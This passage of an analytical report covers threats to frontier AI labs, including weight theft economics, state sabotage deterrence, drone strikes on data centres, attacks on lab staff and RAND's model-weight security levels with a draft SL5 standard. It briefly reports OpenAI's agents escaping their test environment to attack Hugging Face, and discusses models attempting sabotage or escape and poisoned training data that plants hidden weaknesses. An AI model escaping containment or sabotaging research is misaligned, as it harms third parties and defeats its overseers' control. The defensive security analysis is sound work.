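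If every lab held back its best models, copiers would have to learn from older ones and would probably fall further behind. Stealing the weights would then become more attractive to anyone who wanted to catch up. In the earlier example, a fivefold rise in the model's value made theft profitable for the competitor firm, with an expected gain of twice the costs and penalties. Theft still isn't worth the risk while the firm can get more than half of the model's value by copying it, but it becomes worthwhile once the lab takes the model off the market.

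## Sabotage and physical attack

The adversaries described so far want a lab's work for themselves. Others want the lab to slow down or stop, and stealing its model may do little to help them. Some may be states that fear what a rival would do with a far better AI system, and some are individuals who believe AI will kill everyone. Both have more reason to act as a lab gets closer to building such a system.

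### Why a state might sabotage a rival's lab

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that states will threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument and answered its critics.

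The argument is that if one country's AI systems could do AI research without people, each generation could quickly build a better one, and a lead of a few months might become unbeatable. A country with the only superhuman AI scientists might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and the rivals could not rely on its promise never to use them. If that country lost control of its AI, its rivals and allies would all be in danger.

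A state that expects to lose the AI race could try to catch up, but Hendrycks and Khoja think it could also carry out sabotage, and would find that easier to justify than accepting defeat. Frontier data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and they are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a lab needs for the race.

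If every government expects its rivals to react this way, none should risk a bid for dominance. The 2025 paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds.

States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allies' sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and neither Iran nor North Korea could have retaliated as strongly as the United States or China could.

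### When sabotage pays

The decision model needs one change here, because a saboteur gains by avoiding a loss. Let r be the chance that a rival's lab gives its country dominance, H the harm this would do to the state, and s the share of that chance that sabotage removes. Sabotage is worthwhile when

s × r × H > c + d

As before, c is the cost of the operation and d the expected penalty, which now includes retaliation.

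Suppose the harm is $10 trillion. Covert sabotage removes a twentieth of the risk and costs $5 billion, including the expected penalty. A missile strike removes a fifth of the risk and costs $100 billion. These figures are invented, and a government would not put a price on its survival.

| Chance of the rival's dominance (r) | Loss avoided by covert sabotage | Loss avoided by a missile strike | Best choice |
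|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | Neither |
| 3% | $15 billion | $60 billion | Covert sabotage |
| 10% | $50 billion | $200 billion | Missile strike |

Covert sabotage becomes worthwhile when r passes 1%, and a strike becomes the better choice at about 6%. A state can therefore go from doing nothing to launching missiles solely because the lab has made progress, without becoming any less cautious.

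### What the critics dispute

A state has to estimate r from outside the lab, which may be very hard. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state might therefore miss a real breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary cloud project for a bid for dominance and attack it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also treats it as a key assumption that outsiders can detect and interrupt progress early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

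Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated AI research and superintelligence, which leaves time to react. They also say that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, whether or not states threaten sabotage. Even if they are right, a frightened government could still attack a lab that was nowhere near superintelligence.

Sabotage may also cause too short a delay, which would make s small. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. If the missile strike in the example removed only a twentieth of the risk, it would not be worthwhile until r passed 20%. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even if it only makes a rival spend resources on protection. They add that states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

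The most serious objection concerns d, because an attack could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that superintelligence will arrive at one recognisable moment, and fears that threats of sabotage would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

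Hendrycks and Khoja recommend starting with milder sabotage so that each side can learn the other's limits. They say vague threats can work, since American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and no rival seems eager to test that threat. The example also supports their critics' case, because the same threat could protect American data centres.

Much of this dispute is about whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace, but labs could be attacked even if the threats failed to do so. Delaney's estimates in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* help separate these questions. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to be almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. He then gives a 60% chance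 that the United States would back down, which makes the chance of all three about 25%.

Only the first two figures matter to a lab, because an attack would hurt it whether or not Washington backed down. Their product is 42%, which excludes attacks that fail or cause shorter delays. These are one researcher's guesses about a situation that has never occurred, but Delaney was one of the critics, and he considers sabotage far from a remote possibility.

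### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. The strikes disrupted banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service.

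Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS runs work for the US military there, and did not cite AI as a motive. AWS declined to comment on this. An American military contractor said that classified government work stays in facilities inside the United States, though the strikes may have affected some less sensitive data. In July, the Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The claim came through state-linked media, which had strong reason to exaggerate.

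The strikes do provide evidence of how much delay physical damage can cause. The damaged sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, more than six months after the attack, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently. Six months is the delay in Delaney's definition, but AWS was repairing buildings in a region at war and had told customers to move their work elsewhere. A lab with spare computing power in another country could resume training much sooner than it could rebuild.

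The war may affect AI labs too. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi. By September it had still not signed a lease, people familiar with the matter said in the same story. They did not say that the drones were the reason. But a lab that rents space in a building like Amazon's is exposed to attacks aimed at the landlord or its other customers, even if the attackers care little about AI.

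### Threats and violence against lab staff

OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an internal alert said that an activist had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to Wired's reporting, summarised in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. His apparent motive was fear of AI, as he had earlier said he believed OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". The protest group Stop AI identified him as one of its founders, though he had said he was no longer a member. Techdirt also relays an allegation that he may have tried to get weapons. But no one reported an attack, and a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff that there was no sign of an active threat.

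Five months later, early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It hurt nobody, and security guards put out the fire. Less than two hours later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He had allegedly tried to smash the doors and threatened to burn the building and kill the people inside, according to Metro Weekly's *Sam Altman’s Home Firebombed, Then Shot At Days Later* (2026).

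The criminal complaint suggests that opposition to AI was the suspect's main motive. It describes a document he had that named technology leaders, advocated violence and warned of human extinction, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. In December 2025 he wrote on a Discord server run by Pause AI, a group that campaigns against advanced AI, that "it's time to actually act". The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that a moderator warned him against calling for violence and that the group later removed him.

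He faces federal charges over the firebomb and state charges that include two counts of attempted murder. His public defender said the incident happened during a mental health crisis and called the charges too harsh (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman House Attack Case*, 2026). Such a crisis could help explain the attack, though his beliefs about AI would explain why he chose Altman. Police were still looking for a possible accomplice in June (Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). On 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

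Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a car outside the same house. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, then released them without charge. As of 20 April, investigators had not determined whether the shooting was aimed at Altman or connected to the first attack, so it should not count as evidence of hostility to AI.

The lockdown and the firebombing show that fear of AI can lead to violence without any of the calculation in the sabotage model, though neither involved a state or a plausible way to halt OpenAI's research. Someone who believes that a lab will kill everyone may not care about the penalty, d, which deters most criminals.

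### What protection against theft leaves exposed

An attacker can strike a data centre from the air without a password, an employee's help or a copy of the weights. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at AWS sites are meant to keep out intruders and cannot stop a missile. Data centres are hard to hide and cannot be moved. They depend on power and cooling, so an attacker can shut one down without destroying the computers inside. The Iranian strikes in the Gulf cut power, and fire-suppression systems caused water damage.

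Protection against theft is more useful against cyber sabotage, since an intruder who wants to spoil a training run must first get into the network. But a saboteur only has to change something inside, whereas a thief has to get a very large file out unnoticed. Delaney adds that China might merely claim to have planted malicious code, and the United States would then have trouble trusting its own models. To check such a claim, a lab needs protected earlier copies of its code, data and weights, though each extra copy of the weights is another that thieves could steal.

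Better protection against theft might encourage sabotage. A country that can steal its rival's latest model is less likely to fall far behind, which lowers r, as Wildeford and Delaney's analysis implies. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cyber security as an option for keeping MAIM stable. But this would hurt a lab overall, because weaker security also helps attackers who have no interest in the balance of power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if labs became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the only threat left would be missiles.

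### Defences against sabotage

Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending AI sites, and keeping spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to discourage attacks by making the AI industry able to survive them. A company can build spare capacity itself but would need a government to shoot down missiles.

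Spare capacity has to be far enough away to escape the same attack. AWS groups its data centres into zones, at least three to a region and all within 100 kilometres of each other, and a region can lose one zone and keep running. If each of three zones has an independent 1% chance of an accident that closes it for part of the year, the chance that at least two have such accidents is only about 0.03%. But an attacker can hit two zones on the same night, as Iran did in the Emirates. Backups in another country would guard against this, though moving a large training run there would require a comparable supply of chips.

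Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance. The 2025 paper instead proposed building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Mazarr expects hardening to make an attack less likely, because a state has less reason to strike first if the strike will not work. Which effect hardening has probably depends on whether rivals can still see what a protected site is doing. A lab that hardens its buildings while its government allows some inspection would be less alarming than one that does so in secret.

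Staff need more ordinary protection. Guards put out the fire at Altman's house and confronted the suspect at OpenAI's headquarters, and in 2025 a warning let the company lock its offices before anyone arrived. A company can afford guards for its chief executive's home much more easily than for thousands of employees' homes. Guards would also be little help against a state, and Delaney lists frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers among the things China might do.

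## Whether the record shows a growing threat

Most of the known attacks on AI labs became public in 2026, which looks like a steep rise. But the public hears of an attack only if someone notices it and then reveals it, so

reported incidents = attempts × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

In this invented example, one lab faces the same number of attempts in two successive years.

| | First year | Second year |
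|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that the lab detects an attempt | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that a detected attempt becomes public | 10% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 4 | 12 |

Reports triple although the attackers did nothing new. Reports can also stay flat while attempts grow. If attempts had tripled to 600 while attackers got better at hiding, cutting the chance of detection to a third of its first-year level, the public would still have heard of only four.

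Detection does seem to be improving. Mandiant is a Google business that investigates break-ins for other companies. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that victims were the first to notice the intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. These percentages leave out break-ins that nobody found, so they don't measure the chance of detection. But if labs have improved as much as Mandiant's clients, they are now catching intruders they would have missed in 2023.

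Reports also come late, and several years' worth came out in 2026. In September 2026, US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models and dated the practice to at least late 2024. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI wasn't reported in newspapers for more than a year. Prosecutions also lag. The two main insider cases led to arrests in 2024 and 2026, but Linwei Ding, the defendant in one of them, began copying Google's files in 2022. Two cases are too few to show a trend, whichever dates one uses.

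### What else grew, and who gains from alarm

Attackers now have more lab employees to target. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, Dean (2025) estimated that about 1,000 employees of the leading American lab had broad access to its research insights, and expected about 2,000 in 2026. If an attacker sends one deceptive email to each of them, this growth doubles the number of attempts without raising the risk to each employee. Labs have also added data centres, outside suppliers and hundreds of millions of users.

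More people are also asking about security at the labs. Reuters and the New York Times have both investigated OpenAI's security, and members of Congress have demanded details from several companies. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned about job applicants using false names, which it might never have mentioned without the sale.

A lab can gain from stressing the danger. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic described protecting the most powerful models as a matter of national security that requires the government's co-operation. That may well be true, but the company would also benefit if the government took on part of the work. Complaints about copying support American restrictions on Chinese competitors. Brockman recommended several OpenAI products in the post where he urged every organisation to act quickly against AI-powered attackers, though he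 noted that competitors sell similar ones.

A lab also has reasons to keep quiet, since a break-in worries customers and investors. On 10 August 2026, dozens of members of Congress, led by the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. The companies answered in part, but in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar complained that neither was as open as the members had asked. Even after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, outsiders could not tell whether its account understated or overstated the attack. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported that the FBI declined to comment while others called for more transparency.

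Because of these incentives, the public record probably over-represents copying compared with break-ins and insider incidents. A lab that accuses a rival of copying its model looks like a victim with a product worth copying, while admitting that an intruder read its internal messages makes a lab look careless.

### Whether there are more attackers

The best measure of whether the threat is growing would be the number of attempted attacks per employee, counted the same way each year, but no lab has published one. When OpenAI raised its top reward for reports of security flaws, it didn't say how many reports it receives, and that number would probably rise with the reward whether or not the threat grew.

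In autumn 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, requested data that would come close to the missing figure. His letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asked about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights. None of the companies immediately replied to Reuters' questions about the letters, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Their answers would reveal attempts they had detected but not disclosed, but would still omit any they had failed to detect.

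Until then, the nearest substitute is the technology sector's share of all attacks, which doesn't change if detection and disclosure improve equally in every sector. High-tech companies made up 10.6% of Mandiant's investigations in 2024, according to Google Cloud (2025), and 17% in 2025. They overtook financial companies, whose share fell from 17.4% to 14.6%.

This is a large shift, and it fits the idea that AI has made technology companies more attractive. But other firms' figures don't agree with it:

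| Source | Period | Technology's share of intrusions | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | 2024 | 10.6% | Behind finance and business services |
| Mandiant | 2025 | 17% | First |
| CrowdStrike | 2024 | 23% | First |
| CrowdStrike | First quarter of 2026 | 20% | First |

CrowdStrike, a security company, counts intrusions in which a person, rather than automated malware, works inside the victim's network. The 2024 figure, from CrowdStrike (2025), and the 2026 figure, from TechInformed, suggest that the share was flat or slightly lower, although a single quarter may not represent a year. The 2025 chart in CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) may contain an error, because it repeats all ten of the 2024 percentages with a different list of sectors, so it can't fill the gap. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) ranks manufacturing first for 2025, at 27.7%, and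 finance second, at 27%. Each firm sees mainly its own clients, so a change in who hires Mandiant could change its ranking even if attackers behaved the same way.

CrowdStrike's publicity is also inconsistent about whether the technology sector's ranking has changed. In a June 2026 press release, CrowdStrike (2026) called technology "now the most targeted industry in the world" and connected this to AI assets. On the web page for the same report, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that the sector had led "for the past several years". If so, its lead predates much of the recent progress in AI.

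Another difficulty is that very few technology companies train frontier models. Attackers often break into a software supplier to reach its customers, and they would do so even if AI didn't exist. According to TechInformed, criminals, not spies, carried out 65% of the hands-on intrusions that CrowdStrike saw at technology companies. Criminals also offered to sell access to 277 technology companies, a rise of nearly 30%.

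CrowdStrike also attributes 58.5% of state-sponsored intrusions in the sector to groups linked to China. That figure excludes a North Korean group that places remote workers in companies under false identities and accounts for 47% of the sector's state-sponsored hands-on intrusions. If both percentages count the same kind of intrusion, including that group would cut China's share to about 31% and raise North Korea's to about 59%. A Chinese embassy spokesperson told Reuters that China opposes hacking.

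Any growth in threats to AI labs also has to be compared with growth across all sectors. CrowdStrike saw China-linked activity rise by 38% across all sectors in 2025, so a 38% rise at a lab would only match the general trend. Security Magazine (2025) reports that the share of Mandiant's active groups motivated by espionage fell from 10% in 2023 to 8% in 2024, although the number of such groups may still have risen.

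The evidence for "numerous" is therefore moderate for companies that copy models and weak for spies and thieves. Six companies have been accused of copying, and the Chinese papers and patents that Reuters reviewed confirm that the practice is common. For break-ins, Mandiant's figures are consistent with the claim, CrowdStrike's aren't, and neither firm reports on labs separately.

### Whether they are more persistent

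Dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and its discovery, roughly measures persistence. Mandiant's median was 10 days in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. For espionage and for North Korean workers with false identities, the 2025 median was 122 days. Intruders who used a hidden tool called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their records of network activity after 90 days, so they couldn't find out how such an intruder got in or everything it did.

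Kutscher thinks the rise in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days probably reflects attackers who are better at evading defences. But the median would rise too if spies made up more of the cases, even if no spy stayed longer than before. Dwell time also depends on the defender, since intruders can stay longer at a company that doesn't look for them.

None of these figures is for AI labs. Almost all the attackers that labs have reported returning after being blocked or exposed are copiers, such as Moonshot and the resellers of Claude. No lab has described a spy or a criminal gang returning after its removal. This is moderate evidence that copiers are "tenacious" and "persistent". The same claim about other attackers is plausible but nearly untested.

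The bias here probably runs against OpenAI's forecast, since the most patient intruders are the least likely to appear in anyone's statistics.

### Whether they are better equipped

This part of the claim has the best support, because some of the evidence doesn't depend on anyone detecting or disclosing an attack. Researchers can test publicly available models, and the results have improved quickly. OpenAI's published scores on hacking exercises nearly tripled between August and November 2025. Attackers can buy many of the same models or download open ones that are only months behind.

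The sale of better tools doesn't show that attackers are using them. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks in 2025 by adversaries that use AI, but part of that rise could come from existing attackers starting to use AI. Suppose ten groups each carry out ten attacks a year, and the number of groups using AI goes from four to eight. The count of attacks by groups that use AI doubles, from 40 to 80, while the total stays at 100. However, CrowdStrike adds that most of the groups that adopted AI also attacked more often. It also found that using AI successfully usually takes technical expertise, so the tools may have helped experienced attackers more than beginners.

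Mandiant is more sceptical about the effect on victims. Kutscher writes that his firm does not consider 2025 the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI", and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. This is a serious point, but Mandiant's cases end in December 2025. In 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown flaws, and two security firms used AI to get into OpenAI and Anthropic.

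There is strong evidence that attackers can now be better equipped, and moderate evidence that labs' actual adversaries are. The record includes no hostile break-in at a lab in which investigators can show that the attackers succeeded because of AI. The Hacktron and Cathedral researchers were testing the labs' defences, and the Hugging Face attackers were OpenAI's own agents.

### Forecasts of stolen weights

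Several forecasts can be compared with events. Dean expected that China would steal the weights of the leading American lab's best model in early 2027, and that the US government would find out within a month and then help the lab improve its security. He also polled security professionals at AI security workshops on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and said the answers showed "strong consensus". People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most.

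Dean's date has not arrived, but one of his intermediate predictions can be checked. He expected leading labs to reach the third of five security levels for protecting model weights in 2026. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level three on RAND's scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. His forecast of the labs' defences therefore looks about right, although the Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, Reuters could not verify the story, and Dean defines the level slightly differently from RAND.

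His estimate of the number of spies is harder to judge. He assumed that about 0.5% of employees with privileged access at the leading American lab were passing secrets to China in 2024, roughly the rate of spying among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. He expected the rate to reach 1% in 2026, or about 20 people if the lab had 2,000 such employees. The only publicly known case from 2026 is an arrested OpenAI engineer with links to Saudi Arabia, and no one has been proven to have directed the engineer. Either the estimate is far too high or nearly all the spies remain undetected, and public evidence doesn't show which.

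On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* gave a 41% chance in May 2026 that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2027 that a cyberattack had stolen a model's weights. None had done so by early December. That estimate was probably too high even in May, because a lab would have to suffer a theft, detect it and disclose it. If a lab had an even chance of discovering and announcing a theft, a 41% chance of an announcement would imply an 82% chance of a theft. Two trading bots that bet against an announcement put its chance at 18% and about 25%.

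Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, have been more cautious about particular cases. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026), 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that the agents that attacked Hugging Face would be confirmed to have taken any OpenAI weights. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked about a leak or hack by 2023. Forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and it did not happen.

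### What the lack of a confirmed theft is worth

No lab has publicly confirmed that an outsider stole a frontier model's weights. Silence of this kind lowers the probability that a theft has happened, by an amount that depends on k, the chance that the public would know of one. If someone starts with a probability π that a theft has occurred, the probability after hearing nothing is

π(1 − k) / (1 − πk)

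In the second year of the invented example, detection was 30% and disclosure 20%, which makes k 6%. Someone who started with an estimate of 50% would lower it only to about 48% because of the silence. If k were 90%, the same person would lower it to about 9%.

Each value of k may be realistic for a different kind of thief. A criminal who wants a ransom has to tell the victim. Mandiant reports that attackers revealed the breach themselves in 14% of all its 2025 investigations, but in 44% of those involving ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An activist who wants everyone to have the model would publish it. The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore good evidence that neither kind of thief has stolen a current frontier model.

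An intelligence service gains most by keeping a break-in secret, and the lab may not know it happened. If the Financial Times' sources are right, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot reliably keep out the most capable states, so they probably cannot always detect an intrusion either. Mandiant's median time to detect espionage is 122 days. At that rate, a lab that lost its weights in early September 2026 would not notice until January 2027.

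## Security levels and where the labs stand

OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly rank at or just below level three on the security scale from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. The report lists 38 ways to steal a model, from exploiting outdated software to a military takeover of the building. RAND asked experts how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. Each security level corresponds to a class of attacker, and RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the route it blocks. Eight of the 38 routes are probably feasible only for leading intelligence services, so a lab that has never prepared for such services may have overlooked those routes.

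Each of the five benchmarks includes everything in the levels below it. RAND offers them as a starting point for security teams and warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### One file at five levels

Imagine a lab whose newest model is a two-terabyte file. The table shows how the lab would treat that file at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who can read the file | Where the file sits | How data leaves |
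|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff with a login, whose access the lab records | Company or cloud machines, possibly including laptops | Over ordinary internet connections |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening | Staff who log in with a physical security key | Servers in guarded data centres | Over encrypted connections, while the lab tracks copies of the file |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Nobody directly; approved staff use the model through a restrictive program | A central store on dedicated machines | Through that program, under constant monitoring |
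| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | As at SL3, but specialised hardware controls the access | Isolated machines that, where possible, keep the weights encrypted outside the processor | No faster than a limit built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those services | As at SL4, and nobody works on the site unsupervised | A network with no outside connection, except when the model serves customers | In small amounts, under very strict rules |

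A lab gets much of SL1 by using modern software and a reputable cloud provider. SL2 mainly requires doing ordinary things thoroughly, such as updating software often, enforcing strong logins everywhere and paying outsiders to look for flaws. But SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. An engineer with the right login could copy all two terabytes, and the lab might find out only from its logs.

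At SL3 the lab assumes that an attacker may already be inside, as an employee or with an employee's stolen login. Researchers can no longer open the file and instead work with the model through a program that allows only simple forms of access. Several people must approve sensitive actions. The lab also plants decoys to expose intruders, searches the premises for unauthorised devices, and hires an elite outside team to attack it, including from an insider's position.

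The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters less if people can use the model only through a well-designed interface, because the weights are then much harder to copy.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

At SL4, the lab builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. One of these is a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Copying out a file of S bytes at a limit of R bytes per second takes at least S/R seconds. Copying a two-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours over an office connection of one gigabit per second, but more than seven months at 100 kilobytes per second, even if nobody noticed the theft.

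The limit works because a model's answers are tiny compared with the model. At about 4.5 bytes per token, a limit of 100 kilobytes per second allows roughly 22,000 tokens per second, which is plenty for a research team. But a popular product that sent 1,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million people would need 450 gigabytes a day, and a limit high enough to allow this would let the whole file out in under five days. This may explain some of the heated debate that RAND reports among its experts. Some called such limits an extremely useful tool that need not hinder legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to that work.

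SL4 also affects people who never work with the weights. The lab vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and lets its security team refuse compromises that other departments want. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience far more than the lower levels do.

### Eight layers of defence

The number of independent layers of protection rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a 30% chance of failing against a strong attacker, and the failures were independent, all the layers would fail together 9% of the time at SL3, 0.8% at SL4, and less than 0.01% at SL5. Real layers are rarely independent, because one bribed administrator or one flaw in a shared supplier's equipment can defeat several at once. Layers also protect only the routes they cover, so a thief can bypass all eight if the lab has forgotten a second copy of the file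 on a less secure server.

SL5 is a goal as well as a benchmark. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop the attackers each level is meant for, but SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5. It said that some of the measures might take years to put in place, and that a lab would probably need help from the national security community to achieve them all. It also called for more research into how a lab could meet SL5 while still selling access to its model.

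### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn that goal into something labs can build. Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders, said in the talk *Security* that the group involved about 40 people from across the industry. By March 2026 its technical group alone had 100 members, including engineers from frontier labs, government security specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

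*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft that covers only the measures labs must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It adds these to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. The draft is mainly for a lab that has almost automated its own AI research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues expect such a lab to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the lab would lose less by cutting the model off from the internet.

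In the example, the lab would move its most sensitive research onto a network with no outside connections. The machines and everyone using them would be in "Red Zones", shielded rooms that block sound and radio signals and normally have no windows. Staff could not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times, and anyone else, including a supplier's technician, would need an escort.

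The two-terabyte file would sit in a "weight enclave", a smaller network within a single building. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed could run there, so a researcher could not log in and experiment. AI agents could still write and run experiments in confined environments outside the enclave. Hardware would limit the data flowing out, and staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives.

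Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an attacker could plant harmful material in training data, for instance to sabotage research or create a hidden weakness in the model. Their draft would therefore have the lab hold all outside data in a separate area until staff had screened it.

The lab would assign every employee to one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone would fill in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the top two levels would also require interviews with the employee and people who know them. From the third level up, staff would have to report contacts with foreigners. Those with custody of the weights would also accept restrictions on their work after leaving. If these rules had applied to Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged with bugging OpenAI's conference room, he might have had to disclose his contacts with Saudi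 officials. The rules would work better against careless employees than against someone willing to lie on the form.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to resist a leading state. A lab can interview references but cannot see classified intelligence about an applicant. They also leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens, and how much monitoring is feasible in US states that restrict it, such as California and Illinois.

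No one knows how to reliably detect harmful training data, either. The draft requires screening anyway, but acknowledges that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Another open question is whether encryption can protect a long-distance link between two sites from a leading state. The draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. Even so, it bars any direct network link between enclaves. Labs that want to train one model across several data centres would have to carry encrypted drives between them, perhaps daily. According to the draft, this may make such training impossible.

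The chips may not be ready in time either. SL5 requires AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer they are plugged into. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on that computer's processor for this protection, and Nvidia does not claim that they withstand physical attack. A lab cannot add these features after buying the chips, so it has to persuade manufacturers years in advance to include them.

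A lab's chief security officer would also certify the lab's own buildings, whereas the US government accredits the secure rooms on which the standard is based. The paper lists self-certification as an open question. It is a serious one, since the officer would work for a company under pressure to move quickly.

The draft treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or escape as a kind of insider, but leaves defences aimed at such models to later versions. Four months after the draft's date, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The isolated network would help against such an escape, but a model inside an enclave would already be past most of the defences.

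The group has begun to test some of its ideas. According to MATS, a research training programme in which Thiergart takes part, her team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs.

### Protecting what researchers know

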